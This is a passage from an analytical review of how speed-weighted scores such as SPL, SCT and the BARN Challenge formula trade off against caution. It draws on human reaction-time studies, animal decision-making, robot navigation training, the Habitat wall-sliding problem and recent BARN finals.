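Bogacz and colleagues also analysed a rule that subtracts points for errors, much like the collision cost $c$ in the comparison of two robots. If one error cancels three correct answers and there is no extra wait, the best decision time in the same example is 1.5 seconds, with 3.6% errors. If errors carry no penalty and the next question comes immediately, the best policy is to guess at once.

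### Experiments with people

Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews the ways experimenters push people towards speed or accuracy. The simplest is to tell them which one matters. In *Pupillometric investigation into the speed‐accuracy trade‐off in a visuo‐motor aiming task*, 17 people made aiming movements under instructions to be fast, to be accurate or to balance the two. They responded sooner and hit the target less often when told to be fast than when told to be accurate.

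Instructions are vague, however, so the psychologist Paul Fitts used points instead. He set a time limit that separated fast answers from slow ones and paid participants according to one of these schedules:

| Schedule | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong but fast | Wrong and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours speed | +1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Favours accuracy | +1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Fitts's two schedules differ only in where they place the same two numbers, yet they changed both speed and accuracy, even without any instruction to hurry or take care. SCT penalizes slow successes less than either schedule does, since it gives them partial credit and never ranks them below a failure. But a failure earns zero under SCT, whereas both of Fitts's schedules deducted points for an error.

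Other experimenters set deadlines. Heitz describes an experiment in which he and Engle gave people time limits of 200 to 700 milliseconds to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH. The two researchers compared people with high and low working memory capacity. On strings with conflicting letters, both groups were close to guessing at the fastest speeds and reached about the same accuracy when they had enough time. In between, accuracy rose faster with time in the high-capacity group. A test with a single deadline could have shown a clear difference between the groups or none, depending on the deadline's length.

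People also respond to incentives that nobody points out to them. When experimenters lengthen the pause between questions, participants can raise their reward rate by answering more slowly and accurately, and many do slow down. Heitz notes that this adjustment can take 20 trials or more and that some people never make it.

It is less clear how closely people follow the incentive. Heitz cites experiments in which participants came close to the threshold that earns the most reward. Bogacz and colleagues describe a study by Maddox and Bohil in which people gave up some reward to be right more often, even when told to earn as much as possible. If people value accuracy for its own sake, that protects them a little from a scoring rule that favours haste. A robot trained only on the score would not value accuracy in this way unless its designers made it do so.

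All these experiments change the incentive and measure the effect. Slowness is harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because someone who answers slowly may be taking care, or may be tired or stuck. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks and found no consistent relationship between small changes in speed and accuracy. Even in the aiming experiment, the correlation between time and accuracy from one movement to the next averaged only 0.07.

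### What animals do when errors are expensive

Animals adjust their speed and accuracy to the consequences of mistakes. *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making* (Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, 2009) reports that bees choosing between similar colours become more accurate, and usually slower, when experimenters penalize their mistakes. Bees that had encountered camouflaged crab spiders, which ambush insects on flowers, also flew more slowly and scanned flowers for nearly twice as long as they needed to spot a conspicuous spider.

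Male guppies from streams with many predators took longer to choose a chamber in a maze than males from safer streams. The researchers don't know whether the fish inherit this caution or learn it. Rock ants adjust their speed as a group. Their scouts start moving the colony into a new nest once enough ants have gathered there. When the old nest has been destroyed, the scouts start the move with fewer ants there and make more mistakes.

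Haste can also be the better strategy. A bee that lands on the wrong flower usually loses only a little nectar, so it may collect more by accepting some mistakes than by checking every flower. Mice also favored speed in a smelling task where a guess had a 50% chance of a reward. When they could set their own pace, they sniffed briefly and were less accurate than when the experimenters made them wait. Their accuracy at their own pace was therefore lower than their sense of smell allowed.

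### Four attempts at a single score

Psychologists often tell participants to answer as quickly and as accurately as possible. Since nobody can maximize both, each person settles on a compromise, and two equally able people can produce quite different results. Researchers have proposed several combined scores, partly in the hope of cancelling out that choice and leaving only ability. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2018), in *Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs(?)*, compared four:

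| Score | How to calculate it | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency score (IES) | Mean time of correct answers ÷ proportion correct | Lower |
| Rate-correct score (RCS) | Number of correct answers ÷ total time on all trials | Higher |
| Linear integrated speed-accuracy score (LISAS) | Mean time of correct answers + proportion of errors × (standard deviation of times ÷ standard deviation of errors) | Lower |
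| Balanced integration score (BIS) | Standardized accuracy − standardized mean time of correct answers | Higher |

For BIS, "standardized" means measured in standard deviations from the average of everyone in the experiment.

IES is the measure most similar to SPL. Its inverse is accuracy divided by time, much as the careful agent's SPL in the break-even rule was its success rate divided by $k$. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (Vandierendonck, 2021) shows that IES stays the same if time and accuracy grow by the same factor, which is the break-even rule with the same ceiling.

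To test the scores, Liesefeld and Janczyk simulated participants with the drift-diffusion model. This let them change the threshold, which represents caution, while keeping the drift rate, which represents ability, the same. In their small worked example, each group has five simulated people:

| Measure | Low threshold | High threshold | Group with the better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time of correct answers | 353 ms | 624 ms | – |
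| Correct answers | 71% | 98% | – |
| IES | 496 | 638 | Hasty |
| RCS | 2.02 | 1.57 | Hasty |
| LISAS | 377 | 658 | Hasty |
| BIS | 0.00 | 0.00 | Neither |

The careful group makes about one error for every fourteen the hasty group makes, but three of the four scores rank the careful group lower. Even with perfect accuracy, it would still have ranked lower on IES, with a score of 624.

The full simulation covered 60 thresholds and six levels of ability. Changing only the threshold shifted IES and RCS by up to two standard deviations, but BIS by no more than 0.12 when the researchers compared two groups. All four scores detected differences in ability, except when the simulated people were close to guessing.

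IES and RCS also weighted speed and accuracy differently depending on how well people performed. They mostly reflected accuracy when thresholds were low and time when thresholds were high. SPL behaves the same way, since agents that nearly always succeed differ in SPL almost entirely because of path length. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found a similar imbalance in real participants, whose IES followed their speed much more closely than their accuracy.

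Liesefeld and Janczyk report that an earlier study, Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), recalculated several published data sets with IES, found that it could change the pattern of results in almost any direction, and advised against using it. Vandierendonck notes that Townsend and Ashby, who introduced IES, had also warned against using it when people might be trading accuracy for speed.

### The dispute over BIS

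Vandierendonck disputed that BIS, unlike other combined scores, stays constant when people trade speed for accuracy. He simulated the same people under instructions favouring speed, accuracy or neither. LISAS and BIS stayed constant when he set the changes in time and accuracy to balance exactly. When he generated the tradeoff with the drift-diffusion model, every combined score changed, including BIS.

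Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, traced much of this disagreement to mistakes in Vandierendonck's analysis. His program had calculated BIS from the times of wrong answers instead of correct ones, and had standardized them by the variation between single trials instead of between averages. In their own 1,000 simulated experiments with a small change in threshold, LISAS showed a significant difference 85% of the time and BIS 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance. On Vandierendonck's data, the corrected BIS still changed with the threshold, but less than the other combined scores did.

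BIS seems to be the least affected by caution of the four, but this is partly a result of standardizing. If one of two groups is clearly slower and clearly more accurate, standardizing puts each group about one standard deviation from the average on both measures, so the differences cancel whatever their size. If the careful group in the example had reached only 85% accuracy instead of 98%, BIS would still have put the two groups within about 0.04 of each other, so it doesn't show whether the added accuracy was worth the lost time. With three groups the differences cancel less completely, and BIS differed significantly in 50% to 60% of the 2018 simulations even though ability was the same.

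These properties make BIS a poor replacement for SPL. Adding a robot to the comparison would change every other robot's score, and Liesefeld and Janczyk consider BIS unsuitable for judging an individual's absolute performance. BIS is also designed to remove the effect of caution, which psychologists usually regard as a nuisance, but someone choosing a robot for a house with small children wants to know how cautious it is.

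Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) describe another approach, fitting a decision model to the data, as "far superior in many ways." Such a model estimates ability and caution separately. They recommend BIS when no suitable model exists.

### From key presses to robots

The reward-rate calculation carries over fairly directly to SCT. Suppose a robot's drive takes 40 seconds plus the time it spends judging whether one gap is wide enough, and a wrong judgement ends the run. If the evidence is as noisy as in the worked example, the robot maximizes its SCT by deliberating for about 2.1 seconds, which leaves a 1.3% chance of error. That is longer than the best time in the laboratory task with an 8-second penalty, because an error loses the whole drive, so SCT rewards careful judgement in this case.

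As with detours under SPL, this holds only if the error ends the run. If the benchmark ignores a scrape against the door frame, the best deliberation time under SCT is zero. Errors rarely go uncounted in laboratory tasks, because the experimenter defines what an error is and records every one.

The consequences of an error are also very different. In the laboratory, a person who presses the wrong key may lose half a point or have to wait a few seconds. A robot's error may injure someone who had no part in choosing the robot's threshold. The animal studies come closer in severity, since a bee that overlooks a spider may die, but the animal that takes the risk is still the one harmed.

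More time may also help a robot less than the model suggests. The sequential test assumes that observations are independent, so mistakes average out. But a robot that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway will probably make the same mistake in the next camera frame. Bogacz and colleagues describe a version of the model in which the strength of the evidence, called the drift, varies between trials and sometimes points the wrong way. Waiting longer then can't reduce the error rate below a certain floor, which is 2.3% if the average drift is two standard deviations above zero. Some language models even collide more when they reason for longer. To get below the floor, the robot needs a different kind of evidence, which it might get by moving to another viewpoint, touching the door gently or asking someone.

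## Do agents trained or selected on these scores behave less carefully?

An efficiency-weighted metric can change how an agent behaves only if researchers use it to train or select the agent. Most of the agents below learn by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and adjusting to collect more reward. Researchers can include the metric in that reward. They can also encourage the agent to finish early with a step penalty for every action or a discount factor that makes later rewards worth less. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and researchers usually choose the one that scores best on a validation set.

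Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare how carefully agents move when they differ only in whether they were trained or selected on an efficiency-weighted score. Existing experiments vary something else, such as the collision penalty, the simulator's physics or a limit on risk. They can show that a particular reward produces careless agents, or which agent a score would select, but not how much of the carelessness in current agents comes from SPL.

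### What a second look costs during training

Wijmans and colleagues included SPL in the reward for their near-perfect navigator. At the end of an episode, the agent receives 2.5 times its SPL. At every earlier step, it receives the number of metres by which that step shortened the remaining distance, minus 0.01. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. The reward has no term for collisions.

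SPL alone makes turning on the spot free, but this reward does not. Suppose the rewards still ahead of the agent are worth $V$, and it first spends $m$ steps on a precaution that brings it no closer to the goal. With step penalty $\lambda$ and discount factor $\gamma$, it loses

$$(1-\gamma^m)\left(V+\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The term with $V$ is the value lost by receiving everything later, and the other term is the sum of the step penalties. On a straight 10-metre route, a perfect run is worth about 9.6 after discounting. The table shows how much value is lost by taking some precautions at the start of that route. Its last column shows how much each precaution would have to lower the risk of a failure that ends the run immediately to make up for that loss.

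| Precaution | Loss through SPL | Step penalties | Total loss after discounting | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full look round (36 turns) | 0 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 34 points |
| Glance 30° aside and back (6 turns) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 6.5 points |
| Detour of 1 metre (4 steps) | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 5.9 points |

Discounting accounts for most of the loss in every row. A full look round doesn't lower the benchmark score, but it reduces the run's value in training by a third. This is hard to blame on SPL, since discounting is standard in reinforcement learning and the researchers might well have used the same factor with any metric. A quick glance reduces the value much less, so checking can still be worthwhile under this reward where the danger is considerable.

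Without discounting, the step penalty outweighs the added safety whenever $\lambda m > \Delta p\,K$, where $\Delta p$ is the fall in collision risk and $K$ is the reward the agent loses in a collision. If a full look round lowers the risk by one percentage point, a collision would have to reduce the agent's reward by 36 to justify the look, more than fourteen times the final reward for a perfect run. If contact neither ends the run nor obstructs the agent, $K$ is zero under this reward and the agent has no incentive to avoid contact.

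Step penalties are still in use. *GLST* (2026), which trains robots to reach a chain of goals, applies a constant penalty at every step to discourage "idling or unnecessary detours", though it also penalizes collisions. A constant step penalty penalizes a robot as much for waiting for someone to pass as for idling.

### Training for speed

Yokoyama and colleagues removed SPL from the final reward so that their robots, which move along curves, would be free to leave the shortest path. The agent got 2.5 for any success, plus the usual reward for progress and a penalty of 0.01 per step. In a second version, they faded out the progress reward over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. After that, the agent's only incentives were to succeed and to do so in fewer steps.

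The second version did better for the robots that could turn while moving, which suggests that hurrying alone does not make agents fail. The success rate of the agent with six actions rose from 93.2% to 98.8%, and its SCT from 82.2 to 88.9. With fifteen actions, success rose from 94.4% to 95.8% and SCT from 81.4 to 86.0. The agent that had to stop to turn barely changed on either measure.

This counts against the idea that time pressure makes agents unreliable, but it is weak evidence about how carefully they behave. Both versions had the same step penalty, so the experiment changed the incentive to follow the shortest path but not the pressure for speed. Yokoyama and colleagues report no collision counts, and these simulations used the 2019 Habitat contest settings, which let agents slide along walls they hit. The researchers turned off sliding only for the agents they put on a real robot.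 An agent could therefore have become faster and more successful while hitting more walls.

They also explain why they didn't remove the progress reward from the start. An untrained agent that almost never reaches the goal would learn to end the episode at once to avoid the step penalties. An attempt that takes 100 steps incurs a total penalty of 1, so trying increases the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 40%. A step penalty can thus favour one form of caution, declining the task, though not because the task is dangerous.

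### When only contact is penalized

A step penalty might do less damage if collisions were penalized heavily enough. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars. The pillars stayed within 15 millimetres of the same positions in every episode, but the arm could not sense them and had to learn from its reward where they were. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05, plus another 0.2 if the arm was inside a pillar. The pillars were not solid, so the arm could pass through one and still reach the goal.

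Hao trained 30 agents with this reward and 30 with an extra penalty that began 80 millimetres from a pillar's surface and grew as the arm came closer. Agents without the extra penalty learned to pass 9.6 millimetres from the pillars on average, while those with it kept 47.9 millimetres away and took paths about 19% longer.

With pillars of the size used in training, the two groups reached the goal without contact about equally often, 92.5% and 94.3% of the time. A score weighted by path length would favour the first group, which skimmed the pillars, because the second group's path was 19% longer and would need a 19% higher success rate to score the same. The original test would not have revealed how differently the groups performed with thicker pillars. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 to 4 centimetres, the first group's collision-free success fell to 32.9%, while the second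 group's stayed at 94.3%.

Raising the collision penalty 25-fold left the clearance at 9.9 millimetres. Raising it 50-fold cut collisions at the training size from 6.5% to 1.0%, but increased the clearance only to 17.3 millimetres. Only two of ten agents reached the goal safely at least half the time with the thickest pillars. A collision penalty is the same at one millimetre of clearance as at fifty, so once the arm misses the pillar, only the pressure for a short path remains.

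Hao did not vary the step cost, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the skimming it caused. Setting it to zero might not have changed much, because the reward also subtracted the remaining distance to the goal at every step. When the arm was more than 5 centimetres away, that penalized delay more than the step cost did.

*BXRL* (2026) describes a simulated car that first learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. Its survival measure rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million training steps and to 0.85 by the fourth million. The car then learned to drive faster and collided more, because the reward for the extra speed exceeded the penalties for the extra crashes. This was a single run with deliberately slowed training and a fixed speed reward, so it illustrates how rewarding speed can make an agent less careful, but doesn't measure the strength of the effect.

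Whether such a trade is reasonable depends on how much progress the reward treats as worth one crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates this for published driving rewards by finding the number of kilometres per collision at which driving is as good as staying parked. It compares the results with estimates for American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The paper also argues that a beginner's need to gather driving experience does not justify lenient collision penalties, because the reward is part of the definition of the task and so should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

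### Sliding along walls

The best-known case of navigation agents learning to exploit contact is sliding along walls in Habitat, the simulator that Wijmans and colleagues used. Sliding raised SPL because Habitat measured each step as a straight line between the agent's starting and ending positions. When an agent slid around a corner, that line could cut through the obstacle, so the recorded path could be shorter than any a real robot could travel.

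In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether results in the Habitat simulator predicted results on a robot. They put tall cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three arrangements, and scanned each arrangement into the simulator. They then ran nine trained models on five routes per arrangement, three times each, both in simulation and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. This came to 810 runs, and the half on the robot took about 40 hours.

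With the settings of the 2019 Habitat contest, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Nine of the 36 pairs of models swapped order in the SPL ranking between simulation and reality. The researchers then tried different test settings without retraining the models. Switching off sliding raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of swapped pairs to five.

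This jump may be somewhat inflated. With sliding on, almost all the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Kadian and colleagues also chose the new settings because these gave the highest correlation on the same nine models. But the exact figures don't affect the main finding that many of the models performed poorly on the robot even though nearly all of them had excellent results in simulation with sliding on.

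It is less clear how badly sliding affected the agents themselves. The nine models combine three training set-ups with three kinds of camera input, and the table shows each set-up's SPL averaged over the inputs. "Noise" means random error in the robot's movements during training.

| Training set-up | Real room | Scanned buildings, sliding on | Scanned buildings, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, no noise | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
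| Sliding off, half noise | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Sliding off, full noise | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

In the scanned buildings, performance dropped the most for agents trained with sliding when it was switched off. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, yet in the real room these agents did as well on average as the best of the others. The noise settings also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. It also uses SPL, which wouldn't show how often the robot bumped into boxes before succeeding.

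The problem here came mostly from the simulator. Changing its physics, while leaving SPL alone, made SPL a good predictor of real performance. Even without SPL in the reward, agents would have benefited from sliding, because sliding past an obstacle gets them closer to the goal and saves steps.

*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) provides evidence of this. Its agents had to find the spot where a photograph was taken. They were rewarded for progress towards the goal, received 10 for success and lost 0.01 per step, but the reward did not include SPL. One agent with a pre-trained vision system succeeded 81.7% of the time when trained and tested without sliding. The same design trained with sliding succeeded only 59.5% of the time in that test. Agents trained with sliding often got stuck and ran out of time, probably because they had learned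 to rely on the walls.

SPL also contributed to the problem, though less. It ignored contact, and because distance was measured in a straight line, some contact looked like efficient navigation. A reward of 2.5 times SPL then carried this error into the agent's training. Measuring the distance along the wall would have removed the impossible shortcuts, but there would still have been no penalty for touching the wall.

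Monaci and colleagues found that sliding was still Habitat's default setting in 2025. Five of the six public code bases they examined had it switched off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on, and its published success rate of 92% made it look nearly equal to a larger system, DEBiT, at 94%. When Monaci and colleagues trained both designs under the same conditions, DEBiT led by 7 points with sliding and by 50 points without it (81.7% against 31.7%).

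Their results also complicate the case for training without sliding from the start. In the test without sliding, FGPrompt's design did better when it had trained with sliding (54.6%) than when it had trained without sliding, and better still after some further training without sliding (65.7%). The researchers suggest that the agent trained without sliding got stuck so often that it rarely saw the goal and never learned to recognize it.

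### What more caution costs in a crowd

Simulated people, like simulated walls, can let robots get away with careless movement. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained robots to cross a 12-by-12-metre space with 20 people in it. Robots trained among people who stepped aside collided in 0.9% of runs with such people, but in 49.5% of runs with people who ignored them. Robots trained among people who ignored them collided in 2.9% of runs with such people. The reward was the same, so the difference came from how the simulated people behaved during training.

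Their main experiment deliberately makes a robot more cautious. The robot predicts where each person will be over the next few moments and draws a circle around each prediction. If the person is outside the circle, its radius grows; if inside, it shrinks by a ninth as much. The circles therefore settle at sizes that contain about 90% of the true positions, and they widen when people behave unpredictably. This is a form of conformal inference, methods that use past errors to set calibrated margins. Training then caps the robot's total intrusion into the circles and into a comfort zone around each person.

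The table compares this robot with one that receives the same uncertainty estimates but has no limit on intrusions. Each cell gives the result without the limit, then with it.

| People in the simulation | Collisions (%) | Success (%) | Time (s) | Path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.9 → 2.9 | 94.1 → 96.9 | 13.4 → 17.5 | 19.9 → 24.3 |
| A fifth of them rushing | 23.0 → 12.8 | 77.0 → 87.2 | 14.1 → 18.3 | 19.0 → 24.0 |
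| Walking in groups | 16.9 → 5.7 | 83.1 → 94.1 | 15.7 → 20.2 | 23.5 → 29.7 |

A collision counts as a failure here, so avoiding one raises the success rate, but not enough to offset the longer path. In the familiar crowd, the more careful robot's path is 22% longer and its success rate only 3% higher. In the other two, its path is 26% longer and its success rate 13% higher. By the break-even rule, a path-weighted score would rank it lower in all three crowds, including the one where it had a third as many collisions.

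How wrong that ranking is depends on how harmful a collision is. In the familiar crowd, the careful robot is better if hitting a person is worse than losing about five successful trips, in addition to the failed trip itself. When people rush or walk in groups, the threshold is less than one trip.

The robot without the limit had no explicit step penalty in its reward, which was 10 for success, −20 for a collision and 2 for each metre of progress. It still took the shorter and riskier routes. So an agent can be hasty even without a penalty for time, and removing efficiency terms from its reward would not by itself make it careful.

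Yao and colleagues also trained versions with looser and stricter limits, so their results can show what selection on a score would do. The last column is each version's success rate multiplied by the shortest average path in the table and divided by that version's own average path. It approximates a ranking by SPL, though the average paths include failed runs.

| Limit on intrusions | Collisions (%) | Success (%) | Time (s) | Path (m) | Path-weighted success |
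|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 97.0 | 18.5 | 25.2 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 96.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 81.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 94.6 | 13.6 | 20.3 | 90.5 |
| 1.0 | 5.7 | 94.3 | 13.5 | 20.2 | 90.9 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 93.8 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 93.8 |

Each loosening of the limit raises both the path-weighted score and the number of collisions. The version with the best score hits people most often and has the lowest success rate, yet a laboratory selecting on that score would keep it. These results come from one training run per limit, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, but the strictest and loosest versions are far apart. Tightening the limit from 0.6 to 0.4 adds more than two seconds per trip and prevents only about one collision in 400 runs. Yao and colleagues nevertheless recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges.

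## Can a slow, careful robot win a timed competition?

Of the robots that completed at least one run, the slowest won the 2026 finals of the BARN Challenge, a yearly contest in which robots drive through tight obstacle courses. The finals rank teams by how many runs they complete and use time only to break ties. The qualifying round, held in simulation, uses an efficiency-weighted score instead.

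The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) contest has been part of the robotics conference ICRA since 2022. Every team programs the same small wheeled robot, which has a laser scanner and a top speed of 2 metres per second.

### How the simulation round scores time

In the qualifying round, each program drives ten times through each of 50 courses that the teams have not seen. The organizers publish a report on every contest under the same title. In the 2026 edition, Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, give the score for one run as

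$$s = S\,\frac{OT}{\text{clip}(AT,\,2\,OT,\,8\,OT)}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without touching anything and 0 otherwise, and $AT$ is the time it took. The ideal time $OT$ is the length of the shortest path divided by the top speed. The clip treats any time below twice the ideal as exactly twice the ideal, and any time above eight times the ideal as exactly eight times. On a 10-metre route the ideal time is 5 seconds, which gives these scores:

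| Time taken | Average speed | Score, 2022–2023 rule | Score since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2 m/s | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 s | 1 m/s | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 80 s | 0.125 m/s | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Any time, with a collision | – | 0 | 0 |

Under the current rule, finishing in less than 10 seconds doesn't raise a robot's score, and taking longer than 40 doesn't lower it further. A robot that could finish in 7 seconds can therefore take 3 more to look, slow down or go around something without lowering its score, an allowance SCT doesn't give.

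The allowance was larger in the first two contests, when the clip began at four times the ideal time. Under that rule, a robot that took 20 seconds and never failed would have outscored any robot that sometimes failed, however fast. Since 2024, the same robot would outscore one that finishes in 10 seconds only if the faster robot failed more than half the time.

### Why the organizers raised the speed for full credit

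By 2023 the best teams had almost reached the highest possible score. KUL+FM, a team from KU Leuven and the research centre Flanders Make, scored 0.2490 out of 0.25. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that the organizers then lowered the limit from four times the ideal to twice the ideal "to encourage faster navigation speed". This raised the maximum score to 0.5.

The change moved some cautious systems down the ranking. In 2023, the INVENTEC team had added safety checks to LfLH, a learned controller that the organizers supply as a baseline. Xiao and colleagues' report on the 2023 contest describes how INVENTEC's program enlarged the robot's outline by 4 centimetres and made the robot back up whenever the laser scan showed an obstacle inside that outline. The team found that a larger margin made the robot stop too often in narrow gaps, while a smaller one left too little time to brake.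 It settled on 4 centimetres with a speed limit of 0.7 metres per second. Mandala and Christmann (2023) report in *The BARN Challenge 2023* that their changes raised the score from 0.2334 to 0.2445.

The contest's web pages, *ICRA 2023 BARN Challenge* and *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge*, list many of the same systems under both rules. The table gives five of those scores as a percentage of the maximum.

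| System | Limit of four | Limit of two |
|---|---|---|
| INVENTEC, 2023 | 98% | 84% |
| Temple University, 2022 | 97% | 81% |
| LfLH baseline | 93% | 87% |
| University of Texas at Austin, 2022 | 92% | 92% |
| End-to-end learning baseline | 82% | 82% |

INVENTEC fell below the baseline it had improved. Its new score is still higher than its speed limit should allow, because a robot that never exceeded 0.7 metres per second over the whole reference path could get at most 70% of the maximum. The recalculated runs may have been faster, or the timed stretch may have been shorter than the reference path.

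Temple's robot slowed to 0.5 metres per second near obstacles, which was just fast enough for full credit under the old rule. A successful run could earn at most 0.25 under that rule, so Temple's score means it must have succeeded in at least 96.6% of its runs. The end-to-end baseline's score exactly doubled under the new rule, so nearly all its successes were fast and its success rate was about 82%. If the organizers rescored the same runs, the new rule ranks the baseline above Temple, even though the baseline failed about 18% of the time and Temple at most 3.4%.

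Temple's low failure rate did not carry over to real courses, so this is weaker evidence of a metric penalizing caution than it appears. In the 2022 finals, Temple's robot completed two of nine counted runs, while the robot from Texas, which ranks highest of the five under the new rule, completed eight.

Scores are now close to the maximum again. In 2026 IN2BOT, a team from the Beijing Institute of Technology, reached 0.4975 out of 0.5, so it failed at most two of 500 simulated runs. Xiao and colleagues say the organizers may raise the maximum once more if enough other teams come as close next year.

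A benchmark on which everyone gets nearly full marks doesn't distinguish between good systems, so the organizers have a reason to change it. They could separate the teams by making the courses harder instead of requiring a higher speed for full credit. They made the finals harder after KUL+FM completed all nine counted runs in 2023, giving the next year's physical courses sharper turns and smaller gaps.

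Time currently has little effect on the scores of fast systems. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports a controller that succeeded in 86.33% of runs on the 300 public courses and scored 0.4313, almost 0.5 per success. An earlier learned controller, DRL-DCLP, succeeded in 84.00% and scored 0.4200. *FlashNav* (2026) reports 94.0% success and a score of 0.462, or about 0.49 per success. *TAME-Nav* (2026) also uses the rule, but measures the shortest path on a map with enlarged obstacles.

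Like SPL, the rule gives every failure a score of zero, which hides differences in safety. DRL-DCLP collided in 6.67% of its runs and CeDR-Nav's controller in 3.00%, but their scores differ by only 0.011. CeDR-Nav's controller failed slightly more often in other ways, such as not reaching the goal.

### The 2026 finals

For the finals, the organizers build three courses out of cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres of room on either side of the robot. Each team gets five timed runs per course, and its three fastest successes on each course count, for a maximum of nine. The team with the most successes wins, and average time decides ties. In 2026 the organizers also had a person steer the robot through each course by remote control, and divided the teams' times by that person's time.

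IN2BOT won with seven successes, although its runs took 5.11 times as long as the human's on average. EW-Glab, from Ewha Womans University, had five successes and took 2.91 times as long as the human, and Team Robo, from Nanyang Technological University, had three and took 2.60 times as long. A fourth team had scored 0.4814 in simulation but completed no runs on the real courses, which were longer and tighter than in earlier years.

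IN2BOT's program uses several precautions that a time-weighted score might discourage. The robot slows down before sharp turns and narrow gaps and speeds up in open areas. It swings outward before a corner instead of cutting it. If an obstacle enters a safety zone in front of the robot, the robot stops moving forward and turns towards the side with more room. IN2BOT still got the highest score in simulation, where nearly all its runs must have taken no more than about twice the ideal time.

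An efficiency-weighted score could have changed the winner of the finals. The table includes three rough scores that the organizers don't use, calculated from the published results. One divides each team's success rate by its average time. The other two apply the simulation formula to each counted run, with the human's time in place of the ideal time. The organizers don't list the human's times, but the teams' results imply about 51, 36 and 24 seconds for the three courses.

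| Team | Successes | Time (human = 1) | Success rate ÷ time | Formula, limit of two | Formula, limit of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 7 of 9 | 5.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| EW-Glab | 5 of 9 | 2.91 | **0.19** | **0.19** | 0.14 |
| Team Robo | 3 of 9 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Dividing by average time puts EW-Glab first, but it is unfair to IN2BOT. Only IN2BOT finished the third course, where it took about seven times as long as the human, and those three runs raised its average. On the two courses that both teams finished, IN2BOT took 36% and 14% longer than EW-Glab, a much smaller gap than the one between their overall averages.

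Scoring each run separately removes this problem, and EW-Glab still comes first with the current limit of two. With the old limit of four, IN2BOT comes first, because every successful run on the first two courses then earns full credit, so only the number of successes matters there. The winner depends on how slow a run can be before it loses points.

It is less clear that IN2BOT won because it was careful. Wireless interference from a neighbouring robot race kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the third course, while IN2BOT had no interruptions there. EW-Glab would have at least tied with two successes on that course, and it had the faster times.

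The limit of three counted successes per course also helped IN2BOT. Each team had one extra attempt per course before it could adjust its program, so each made 18 runs. EW-Glab and IN2BOT both completed seven. On the first two courses, EW-Glab, the faster robot, completed seven of twelve runs and IN2BOT completed four, but five of EW-Glab's successes were on the same course and only three of those counted in the main tally. The fourth, on its extra attempt, earned a bonus that would have brought EW-Glab to six, still one behind IN2BOT. The finals sensibly rewarded IN2BOT for coping with all three courses, but they don't show that its slower driving made any single run more likely to succeed.

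### Did the rule decide earlier finals?

In the three previous finals, the team with the most successes was also faster than the runner-up on every course that both completed:

| Year | Winner | Runner-up | Average times on shared courses, winner against runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | KUL+FM, 9 of 9 | INVENTEC, 6 of 9 | 34 s against 44 s; 56 s against 64 s |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI, 6 of 9 | MLDA_EEE, 5 of 9 | 30 s against 72 s; 35 s against 89 s |
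| 2025 | RRSL, 7 of 9 | RobotiXX, 3 of 9 | 56 s against 83 s; 105 s against 151 s |
| 2026 | IN2BOT, 7 of 9 | EW-Glab, 5 of 9 | 183 s against 135 s; 126 s against 110 s |

In 2022 the team from Texas won with eight successes to the runner-up's four, and the robots drove at about the same speed. By the break-even rule, the winner could have taken almost twice as long and still come first on a time-weighted score. So weighting by time would probably have changed the winner only in 2026. In the other years, the best team was both faster and more reliable.

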